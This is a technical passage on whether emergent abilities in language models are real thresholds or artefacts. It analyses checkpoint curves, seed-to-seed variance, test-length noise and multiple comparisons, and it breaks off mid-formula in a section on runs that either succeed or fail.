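A developer can save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a weaker version of the finished model, and testing it takes very little compute compared with training another one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used checkpoints to get a dense curve from three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They trained these on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, or close to 200 points in total. They plotted scores on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese against the training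 loss at each checkpoint.

On all 12 tests, the three models followed the same curve of score against loss, so a checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model scored about as well as a checkpoint of a smaller model with the same loss. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese equivalent and two versions of a school mathematics test), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

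Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring rule caused the flat stretch. They replaced accuracy on the two multiple-choice examinations with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can register small improvements. The flat stretch and the turning point remained. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before the turning point, but only towards the value that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability, because the models were learning to guess more evenly.

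The turning point in loss corresponds to one in model size. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with size as

*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*,

where *L*∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and *N*₀ and *α* are constants. If scores start to rise at a loss of *η*, they start to rise at a size of *N*₀(*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*). Because loss changes smoothly with size, a gradual climb on one axis is a gradual climb on the other.

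Suppose *L*∞ is 1.7 and *α* is 0.3. Going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.0 would then take a model 5.5 times as large. If one model were exactly at the turning point, with a loss of 2.2, and the next were 13.5 times as large, as at the top of the GPT-3 family, the larger model would have a loss of about 1.93. The whole climb between those two losses would fall inside the gap and look like a capability jump.

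All of this assumes that a partly trained large model resembles a fully trained smaller one. Du and colleagues tested this with 28 more models of 300 million to 6 billion parameters, each trained to the end of its own schedule on 33 to 500 billion tokens. These models also largely fell on common curves. But on the four tests with a turning point, all 28 scored close to chance, so their results confirm the equivalence only for the flat part of those curves. The evidence for the climb comes from the three long runs.

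Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, have since tested the assumption much more widely, with over 6,000 checkpoints. They compared models' loss on general text with their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the model's size or even using a fundamentally different network design had little effect on this relationship, but changing the training text altered it substantially. Two models with the same loss should therefore have similar abilities if they learned from the same text, but a turning point at a loss of 2.2 does not carry over to a family trained on other data. Du and colleagues also warn that losses from different collections of text are not directly comparable.

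Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers rather than the share of questions answered correctly. One of their model series never did better than guessing on a science test, yet its loss followed the same regular curve as on other tests.

Scores are less orderly, even when plotted against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, went up and down, showed no clear trend, or rose suddenly in an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate. Some of this depends on the range of models. Scores on the reading test BoolQ showed no trend in one set of checkpoints but did in another that covered a wider range of losses. A dense set of points can still mislead if it covers too little of the curve.

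*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) concludes that no single formula fits every task. It presents a neural network, trained on published checkpoints, that extends a model's accuracy curve without assuming a shape. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, against 3.56% for logistic curves. But an average over many tasks can hide large errors on the few where accuracy rises suddenly, which are the ones at issue here.

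### Wei's reply about too few sizes

Wei thinks that even if testing many sizes produced a smooth curve, the rise could not be predicted from the flat scores before it. He notes that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but he writes that other behaviours are not predictable "even with 2x less compute."

The checkpoint curves of Du and colleagues look much as he describes. On MMLU, dozens of extra data points show a gradual climb instead of a jump, but the flat stretch before it remains, and extrapolating from that stretch would have predicted that accuracy would stay at 25%. His argument therefore still holds when the gaps are filled in, but only as a claim about prediction.

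Wei wrote that he had seen no substantial evidence that smoother measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that they can for exact answers. Their largest model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, and they predicted performance on the film task across that step to within 9% or 19%, depending on the method. An ordinary test would show that task as flat. Ruan and colleagues forecast later scores from other benchmarks on which the weaker models were already improving. Both results suggest that flat scores are a poor basis for forecasts partly because they leave out most of what is known about the small models. Berti and colleagues also describe research in which emergent abilities were harder to predict than others, but not entirely unpredictable.

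There are also reasons to expect some surprises. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* points out that many real tasks consist of simpler parts, which people often cannot identify until they have solved the task. A developer could therefore predict a model's loss exactly and still not know which new tasks it will solve with ten times the compute. Hu and colleagues' accelerating tasks are another source of surprise.

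Wei's own example, the rise in GPT-3's arithmetic between about 7 and 13 billion parameters, is harder to explain away. The two-digit addition scores from the previous section show a similar rise at the same place, and the formula of Hu and colleagues can be used to test whether the smaller models predict it. A straight line fitted to the six models up to 6.7 billion parameters forecasts a score of about 13% at 13 billion, but the actual score was 55.5%. The exponent *α* is about 0.15 among the smaller models and would have to be about 1.9 between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters to match that score. The test is only approximate, because GPT-3's scores come from single answers rather than repeated attempts. Still, an error this large supports Wei's statement that a doubling in size can be enough to make a forecast fail.

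Unlike the rest of his reply, the example also gives evidence about how sharp the rise is, because the gap between the two model sizes is so narrow. If the addition scores follow a logistic curve from 2% to 100%, the two models' scores imply a transition width of about half an order of magnitude, so most of the rise occurs over a factor of 3.4 in size. That is fast, but a few more models of intermediate size could still trace the slope.

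Both calculations rely on the two scores being typical of their model sizes, but each score comes from a single run. If the 13-billion-parameter model happened to learn addition unusually well, or the 6.7-billion-parameter model unusually badly, the average curve could be much gentler and the forecast error much smaller.

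## How much do two training runs of the same size differ?

Several groups have measured run-to-run variance, the spread of scores among models trained identically except for the random seed. They used models smaller than GPT-3, which outside researchers can't retrain to check its addition scores. They usually report the spread as a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between one run's score and the average of all the runs. Averages over many tests usually vary by less than one percentage point. Scores on single tests often vary by one or two points, and a few vary by much more.

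### Fifty runs of small Pythia models

PolyPythias includes ten training runs at each of five model sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), all on about 300 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues gave the models eight tests. On four of them, all the models did about as well as guessing, so these results are little help in measuring the effect of the seed. The other four tests covered easy school science, a second set of science questions, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. On these, larger models did better than smaller ones, and runs of the same size had similar accuracy, with two exceptions.

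Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. They found two among the fifty runs, both at the largest size, 410 million parameters. The scores alone would be weak evidence that something was wrong with these runs. Fifty runs and four tests give 200 scores, and as an illustrative calculation, ordinary bell-shaped variation would put about five of them outside that range. But these were also the only two runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss during training, so something probably did go wrong in them. Their size is a reason not to assume that bigger models always train more reliably.

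Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the original run at the same size, using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose two models choose the same option on a share *p*ₒ of the questions, and would do so on a share *p*ₑ if their choices were unrelated. Then

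*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the models always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. It reached about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, around the time the models stopped answering at random. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate agreement, and it stayed there until the end of training. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

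Models this different can still have the same score. For example, two models trained with different seeds might each answer 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, or 60%. Both are right on 450 questions, only the first is right on 150, and only the second is right on another 150. Both are wrong on the remaining 250, and choose the same wrong option on 175 of those. They give the same answer on 625 questions, so kappa is 0.5. Changing the seed affects whether the model is right on 300 questions, but the score stays the same because 150 change in each direction.

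### Ten runs at 7 billion parameters

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. They changed only the starting weights and kept the text in the same order, so their figures don't include variation due to text order.

The table gives their results on eight of their tests. The average scores are for the finished models, while the standard deviations are averages over 21 checkpoints during training. The last column shows the item-sampling error, the uncertainty from testing a model on a limited number of questions. It is the published 95% margin of error divided by 1.96, to give a standard error comparable with a standard deviation.

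| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Item-sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 | 0.44 |
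| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed difficult tasks) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Scores vary most between seeds on the two tests with the fewest questions. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95% margin of error, but they are comparing one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. On MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and MATH, one standard deviation between seeds is larger than one standard error from item sampling.

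This matters because independent changes on single questions can move a total score only so far. Suppose that a model trained from a random seed answers question *i* correctly with probability *pᵢ*, and that the seed affects each question independently of the others. The variance of the score over *n* questions is then

(1/*n*²) Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) ≤ *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n*,

where *p̄* is the average of the *pᵢ*. The right-hand side is the square of the item-sampling error. If the standard deviation across seeds is larger than that error, many questions must have changed together. One run may be better than another at a whole group of questions, or may have a different habit that affects all of them.

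On MMLU, the more likely cause is a tendency to pick a particular option letter, because these models were still guessing. One run might favour B and another C. The same ten models scored 37.5% on a version of MMLU that compares the probabilities of the full answer texts instead of the option letters. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.22 points on that version, against 0.57 on the standard one, so part of the variation on the standard test comes from its use of option letters.

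Madaan and colleagues also trained one 13-billion-parameter model for longer on the same mixture of text. Its score on standard MMLU jumped after about 800 billion tokens. The ten smaller models were trained on only 210 billion tokens, so they don't show how much the timing of this jump varies between seeds.

Scores based on probabilities varied less between seeds than scores that count right answers. Madaan and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio, the average score divided by the standard deviation across seeds. The ratio on HumanEval rose from 7 to 124 when they replaced the share of correct programs with a measure based on the probability of the correct answer. A high ratio means that a score is steady, but not that it reflects any ability. For example, the probability-based score for MMLU had a ratio of 348 while the models were still answering no better than chance.

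### Steady averages and unsteady single tests

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times, using a different random seed each time. The seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the training text, which was 21 billion tokens from Marin, a publicly documented text mixture. The three models' average scores on ten tests were 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5%.

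Most of that steadiness comes from averaging. On elementary science questions, one of the ten tests, the three models scored 32.0%, 33.4% and 34.0%. On the COPA test of cause and effect they scored 73.3%, 71.7% and 72.8%, so the model that did worst on the science questions did best on COPA. If the seed affected all ten tests independently, the overall average would have a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. That is close to the measured 0.25, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

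The scores varied much more on parts of BLiMP, a test of grammar. Each BLiMP question is a pair of sentences that differ slightly, and the model is correct if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general tests | 54.3% | 54.0% | 54.5% | 0.5 |
| BLiMP, all parts | 79.7% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 1.6 |
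| BLiMP, agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") | 96.0% | 95.3% | 96.2% | 0.9 |
| BLiMP, quantifiers (expressions such as "at least two") | 77.8% | 72.4% | 79.3% | 6.9 |
| BLiMP, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context | 58.5% | 66.1% | 66.5% | 8.0 |

The models agreed closely on determiners and nouns, which appear constantly in ordinary text. A model that gets them wrong makes many poor predictions, so training corrects these errors. Training text probably gives much less direct practice in telling a misplaced "ever" from a correct one. Two models can therefore handle such sentences differently and still have almost the same loss. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

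These ranges may understate the differences between finished models, because each score is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the scores because BLiMP scores also fluctuate within a single run. They compared two training methods on BLiMP in twelve settings. In six of them, the method that did better at the final checkpoint did worse on average over the six checkpoints. A scaling curve normally uses only the final checkpoint, so it includes these fluctuations as well as the differences between seeds.

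A large spread can also come from a poor test. Van der Wal and colleagues found wide variation in their measures of gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable tests with too few or badly written questions, not to real differences in bias.

Small differences in loss can become large when researchers convert them into amounts of training text. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, studied pre-pretraining, which is brief training on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before any training on ordinary text. They measured how much less ordinary text a model then needed to reach the same loss. With their smallest models (253 to 355 million parameters), they tried 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), using three seeds for each. Pre-pretraining helped with all three seeds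 in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped or hurt depended on the seed.

Converting a difference in loss into tokens makes the result sensitive to small differences, because loss falls slowly late in training. As a hypothetical example, if another 50 million tokens would lower the loss by only 0.01, a difference of 0.01 between two runs counts as 50 million tokens. The model size at which an ability appears is a similar measure, because it is also a position on the horizontal axis.

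Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested pre-pretraining, and at 3 billion parameters it raised the average over the ten general tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with the three seeds. They suggest that their large batches helped keep the results steady. A batch is the text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, and a larger batch makes the adjustment depend less on which passages it contains. Their batches had about 2.1 million tokens, 32 times as many as those of Riazhskykh and colleagues. But the two studies also differ in model size, amount of text and how they measure improvement, so batch size may not be the main reason.

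### Pretraining, fine-tuning and decoding seeds

All the seeds discussed so far are pretraining seeds, which affect the main training of a model from random weights. Papers also use "seed" for the randomness in fine-tuning and decoding. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or style. Decoding is how the model's answer is produced, often by picking each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

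| Kind of seed | What it changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Starting weights and usually the order of the training text | Design, size, text collection and training settings |
| Fine-tuning | Order of the new examples and any newly added weights | The pretrained model |
| Decoding | The random choice of tokens in each answer | The trained model |

"Seed variance" has more than one meaning. Madaan and colleagues use it for differences between separately pretrained models, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses it for differences between repeated tests of the same model. Interpreting a scaling curve with one trained model at each size requires the first kind of measurement.

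In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos found unusually large differences between runs that differed only in their seed. They fine-tuned open models with 21 to 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added sets of weights. After spending several weeks trying to improve the training examples, they repeated one setup with three seeds. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the examples or the training method that they had measured.

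Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe the variation from training as roughly twice the item-sampling error of ±3.4 points. The standard deviation across the three runs is 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the ratio is closer to 2.5. With only three runs, the ratio is very uncertain. As another illustration, if the variation is bell-shaped, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 28 points. Even 2.3 points is above the 1.7-point standard error, so many questions must have changed together.

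The detailed results show some of these shared changes. On the logic questions, the low-scoring model scored 35.6%, while the other two scored 56.2% and 54.0%. It also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. In one comparison, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on false and undecidable statements stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift towards answering "unknown", not to a loss of reasoning ability. All three models still reasoned almost entirely in Greek.

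The models always chose the most probable token, so random decoding cannot explain these differences. But random decoding alone can change a model's score considerably on a short test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* reports 20 repeated tests of nine models on three sets of mathematics problems. One set, from the AIME 2024 competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The reported standard deviations range from 5 to 15 points.

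The upper figure looks too high for a standard deviation, because by the inequality above, independent random answers to 30 questions cannot produce one above 9.1 points. The highest figures may instead be ranges between the best and worst attempts. Even a standard deviation of 5 points could easily change which of two similar models scores higher. Testing the same model many times and averaging the results removes most of the decoding noise and takes relatively little compute, but reducing the uncertainty from pretraining seeds requires training more models.

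### Models above 7 billion parameters

Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier projects that trained the same language model repeatedly, and the largest models on that list are the ten trained by Madaan and colleagues. Early claims of emergence often depended on much larger models, such as the largest in the GPT-3 and Gopher families. The Greek fine-tuning study used models of up to 36 billion parameters, but every run started from an already trained model, so the study cannot show how much separately pretrained models of that size would differ.

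It is also unclear whether run-to-run variance shrinks as models grow. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation was 0.21 points for the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues and 0.35 points for the 3-billion-parameter models of Yamaguchi and colleagues. On COPA, the larger models varied more, with a standard deviation of 2.15 points against 0.82. The results are only loosely comparable because the studies used different training text and changed different parts of the seed, and only the 3-billion-parameter scores are averages over several checkpoints.

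Even at 7 billion parameters, the measurements cover few abilities while they are improving. After 210 billion tokens, the ten models still scored at chance level on MMLU and solved only 4% of the GSM8K problems and 1.5% of the MATH problems. Two runs can hardly differ much on a test that both almost always fail. The ten models are also not public, according to van der Wal and colleagues, so other researchers cannot use them to study the tasks in the early claims of emergence.

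Limited computing power is the main obstacle to larger experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason, choosing more seeds and checkpoints over larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues give the same reason for running most of their experiments only once. One of their 3-billion-parameter models took about 1,136 hours on a single A100 chip, or the equivalent of almost three days on 16 of them. Their experiments at that size used 1.07 trillion tokens in total.

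If training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, all ten PolyPythias runs at 410 million parameters together took less compute than one of the 7-billion-parameter runs. Training a 175-billion-parameter model on the same 210 billion tokens as one 7-billion-parameter run would take 25 times as much compute as that run, and training it with ten seeds would take 250 times as much. With the compute needed for ten seeds, a developer could instead train a single model with ten times as many parameters on the same amount of text.

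## Can ordinary noise create or hide a threshold?

Every score on a scaling curve includes some noise. In the simplest case, models of the same size trained from different seeds score close to a shared average, and large deviations are rarer than small ones. Even this ordinary noise can hide a real threshold or make a flat curve appear to jump. How often this happens depends on the length of the test, the spread between seeds and the number of curves researchers examine.

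### The variance of one point

Let *p* be the average accuracy of all the runs at some size on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Single runs differ from *p* with a standard deviation of *σ*, so *σ*² is the run-to-run variance. If a developer trains one model and tests it on *n* independent questions, the variance of its score is very nearly

*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

The first term measures variation from the random seed, and the second measures variation from the choice of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the square root of the second term as the standard error of a score when each answer is either right or wrong. A longer test shrinks only the second term.

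The measured spread between seeds is usually a little larger than *σ*, because every run takes the same limited test and part of the spread comes from which individual questions each run gets right. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured this part by training the same image classifier 60,000 times. After full training, accuracy on 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, but he estimates that accuracy on unlimited images would have a standard deviation of only 0.03. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half of the test images scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half. Using 0.15 for *σ* in the formula would therefore count some of the noise twice.

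With a much shorter training schedule, the measured spread was 0.56 points, and Jordan estimates that the real spread was 0.52. Language models seem to vary in both ways. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares pairs of models that differ only in their training seed, to see whether chance could explain the gaps between them. More pairs differed significantly than chance predicts on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and fewer did on HellaSwag.

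A single run gives no direct estimate of *σ*, but how much its score fluctuates over the last checkpoints gives a rough indication. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training text in different orders. The tests on which scores varied most between these runs were usually those on which a single run's score fluctuated most near the end of training (*R*² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for text order). A developer can therefore identify noisy tests from a single run, although the spread within a run need not equal the spread between runs.

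### A jump with no ability behind it

Suppose that no model in a family can do some four-option task, so true accuracy is 25% at every size. If the test has 100 questions and *σ* is 2 points, the variance of one score is 4 + 18.75 = 22.75 squared percentage points, which gives a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

If the scores of two neighbouring models are independent, the difference between them has twice that variance and a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If the noise is also bell-shaped, the larger model will score at least 10 points higher about 7% of the time. Across 200 such tasks, about 14 would show a rise that large between the same two models.

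A *σ* of 2 points is on the high side. The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues varied by 0.57 points on MMLU while still scoring at chance level. But using 0.57 would only reduce the 14 false jumps to about 11, because most of the noise comes from having just 100 questions. Longer tests reduce false jumps much more, as these further illustrative figures show for a *σ* of 2 points.

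| Questions | Standard deviation of one score (points) | Standard deviation of a difference (points) | Chance of a rise of 10 points or more | Expected number in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7% | 14 |
| 300 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.03% | 0.05 |

These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. The mathematics test MGSM asks the same 250 problems in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in one language will often fail it in others. Miller finds that this makes the true standard error 1.9 times as large as the simple formula gives. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the factor is 3. If related questions multiplied the item-sampling error in the 100-question example by 1.9, the chance of a false 10-point rise would be 20% instead of 7%.

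### When every model answers the same questions

Researchers normally give all the models in a family the same test, so the scores are not fully independent. If the questions happen to be easy, both models benefit, and the advantage partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two models' results, question by question. The variance of their difference is then approximately

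2*σ*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

Wang examines more than 100,000 pairs of models and finds that the standard error of a difference is usually about the same as that of a single score, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about one half. With that *ρ*, the standard deviation of the difference in the 100-question example would fall from 6.7 to 5.2 points, and the expected number of false jumps in 200 tasks would fall from 14 to about 5.

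This rule of thumb may fail for models that can't do the task at all. If two models guess independently, *ρ* is zero and using the same test doesn't reduce the noise in comparing them. But their guesses can be related, for example if both favour the same option letter.

Using the same questions also makes some of the noise harder to detect. Wang gives the example of two models that each answer a given question the same way every time and get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. Repeating the test will give the same two scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Retraining has a similar limitation. If the questions happen to favor tendencies shared by all runs of the larger model, the false rise will reappear with every new seed, and only new questions would expose it.

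### Many tasks, many chances

A 7% risk matters more when researchers examine hundreds of curves and publish the most striking. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that claims of emergence may suffer from this problem, known as multiple comparisons. They note that BIG-Bench alone has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, and they put the number of combinations at around a million, although the three figures multiply to 88,000. The number of separate chances is smaller still, because many scoring rules suit only some tasks, and different rules applied to the same answers tend to agree.

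There are also more chances for noise to produce a jump in a longer curve. A family of eight models has seven steps between neighbours. In the 100-question example with independent scores, the chance that at least one of those steps rises by 10 points is about 41%. On 200 tasks, about 82 curves would contain such a rise, compared with 14 if only the last step counts.

This distinction matters for the hand-sorted list of BIG-Bench tasks in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper. The list classes 67 of the 210 tasks as emergent, 25 of them in GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only in PaLM. That is fewer than 82 but many more than 14, so the count alone cannot rule noise in or out. The two co-authors who sorted the tasks counted one as emergent only if scores were near chance up to some model size and well above chance at larger sizes, which excludes most isolated blips. They also set aside 40 tasks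 that fitted no category. On 27 of these, models beat chance but their scores had no relation to size, and three had too few questions.

Some short tests remained on the emergent list. One, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so each question is worth about 3 percentage points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may add noise.

Researchers can allow for multiple comparisons by requiring a larger rise. To keep the chance of even one false jump below 5% across 200 independent comparisons, each must have a false-alarm rate of no more than 0.025%. In the 100-question example, the rise would then have to be about 23 points, compared with 11 for a single comparison. For all 88,000 combinations, it would have to be about 33 points. After searches this long, a rise of 10 or 15 points on a short test can't be distinguished from noise, though a much larger one can.

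### Departures from a line through three sizes

The 2022 paper that introduced PaLM used the family's three model sizes to measure "discontinuity", or how far the largest model's score departs from the trend of the two smaller ones. The measure can be positive or negative. Noise affects it more than it affects a simple difference between two scores, because the middle score is used twice, as the end of the first rise and the start of the second.

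Write *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ for the scores at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The second gap is 1.06 times as wide as the first on a logarithmic axis, so the departure from a straight line is

*y*₃ − *y*₂ − 1.06(*y*₂ − *y*₁) = *y*₃ − 2.06*y*₂ + 1.06*y*₁.

If the 62-billion-parameter model scores 5 points too low by chance, the departure from the line rises by about 10 points, even though the largest model is no better than expected. If the models' scores are independent, the variance of the departure is about 6.4 times the variance of one score (1² + 2.06² + 1.06²). In the 100-question example, the departure then has a standard deviation of 12 points, so noise alone would put about 20% of tasks more than 10 points above the line and another 20% more than 10 points below it. If the shared test gives a correlation of one half between each pair of models' scores, each of these shares falls to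 about 14%.

Noise is equally likely to push the measure up or down, so upward departures alone are weak evidence of emergence. It is more useful to measure how far they outnumber downward ones. Even a clear excess would not show that abilities arrive abruptly, because a gradual S-shaped rise also bends upwards in its first half and downwards in its second.

Noise can also make a task look less predictable than it is. Heineman and colleagues used small models to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 tasks. The forecasts were generally worse on tasks where the larger model's score fluctuated more over its last 30 checkpoints, with a correlation of 0.65. The researchers suggest that these fluctuations limit how accurate any forecast can be, except by luck. A 3-point miss on a noisy test is therefore weaker evidence that the forecast got the trend wrong than the same miss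 on a steady test.

### How noise hides a threshold

The same noise can make a real jump look gradual. Suppose that four models have true accuracies of 25%, 25%, 45% and 45%. If chance raises the second model's score by 7 points and lowers the third's by 7, the measured scores are 25%, 32%, 38% and 45%, an almost steady rise. With 100 questions and a *σ* of 2 points, errors at least this large in those directions would occur on roughly one task in 150. Noise would much more often shrink the jump without hiding it so completely. The measured rise between the second and third models would be less than 10 points, half its true size, about 8% of the time.

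Noise can hide a smaller threshold altogether. If true accuracy rises from 25% to 35%, the larger model will score no better than the smaller one about 8% of the time. These examples again assume independent scores.

Averaging several runs reduces such errors, but it can blur a threshold if the runs reach it at different points. Suppose ten runs each jump from 25% to 45% during training, the first after 600 billion tokens and the others at intervals of 50 billion. Their average climbs by 2 points at a time and reaches 45% only after 1,050 billion tokens, although no single run improved gradually. The same would happen if a developer trained a model family several times and the jump fell between different sizes each time. Plotting the separate runs as well as their average would show whether each run jumped or improved gradually.

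Averaging the checkpoints of a single run has the same drawback. If the model acquires an ability during the averaged period, the average is an intermediate score that doesn't describe the model before or after the change. Averaging is useful when scores fluctuate around a steady level, and Heineman and colleagues find that it consistently reduces noise. On the harder science questions of ARC Challenge, the scores of a 1-billion-parameter model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points.

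### Weak ability that scores zero

On tasks where guessing almost never works, a short test can make a weak ability look absent. A model with a true accuracy of *a* gets all *n* independent questions wrong with probability (1 − *a*)^*n*. A model with a true accuracy of 1% would score zero on a 100-question test 37% of the time. A score of zero on that test is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

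Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether this had happened with GPT-3. They generated extra questions for two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, and still counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right. On the larger tests, all the GPT-3 models they could use scored above chance, including the smallest. Accuracy also fell by a roughly constant factor with each extra digit in the answer, as expected if a model has to get every digit right separately.

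This result undermines the claim that the smaller models lacked the ability, but it is weaker evidence about how sharply the ability grows. A rise from a fraction of a percent to a high score is still a capability jump on an ordinary vertical axis. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the improvement as smooth, but they had only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Using more test questions can make each model's score more precise, but it provides no data on models between those two sizes.

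Weak ability is also hard to detect on a four-option test, where a model with a true accuracy of 27% is only 2 points better than guessing. Reducing the standard error to 1 point, half that advantage, takes nearly 1,900 questions. If *σ* is also 2 points, adding questions won't show whether the advantage comes from the model size or from one lucky run.

### Jumps that noise cannot explain

GPT-3's two-digit addition score rose by 43.6 points between the models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This rise is far too large to be ordinary noise. Even if the test had only 100 questions and *σ* were 2 points, it would be 6.6 standard deviations and well above the 33 points needed after 88,000 comparisons.

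The rise on MMLU is smaller, at 17.9 points, but the test is so long that item-sampling error is negligible. For this rise to be only three standard deviations, *σ* would have to be about 4.2 points, over seven times the 0.57 that Madaan and colleagues measured. Their models still scored around chance, and more capable models might vary more, but a sevenfold increase would be large.

A smaller rise is more convincing if the next larger model also scores well. A lucky score is unlikely to be followed by another, so a false jump will usually disappear at the next size. In the 100-question example, one model with no ability reaches 35% about 1.8% of the time, but two given models with no ability both do so only about 0.03% of the time if their scores are independent. This check is impossible when the first model to succeed is also the largest in its family, as with GPT-3 on MMLU.

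Other model families can then provide the repetition. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all score close to random guessing on MMLU up to about 10 billion parameters and well above it at 70 billion or more. If each family had an independent 7% chance of a false jump, all three would show one about 0.03% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because the families share the same test questions, but they were trained separately, so lucky seeds are very unlikely to explain all three jumps.

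All these calculations assume that scores at each size scatter around a single value. But Wang points out that some seeds can make training fail completely. If the smaller of two neighbouring models failed this way and the larger did not, the gap between their scores could be far bigger than the usual spread between runs would suggest.

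## What if runs of the same size either succeed or fail?

Training runs of the same model size can split into two groups, one that does a task well and one that fails almost completely, with few scores in between. These scores are bimodal, and the success probability is the share of runs at a given size that succeed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (ICML 2026), Zhao and colleagues argue that sudden breakthroughs come from such splits. When a successful run follows a failed one on the curve of score against model size, the score jumps, even if the success probability rose only a little.

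### A mixture of successes and failures

Suppose that a share *q* of the runs at some size succeed, with an average score of *μ*₁, and that the failed runs have an average score of *μ*₀. The average over all runs is then

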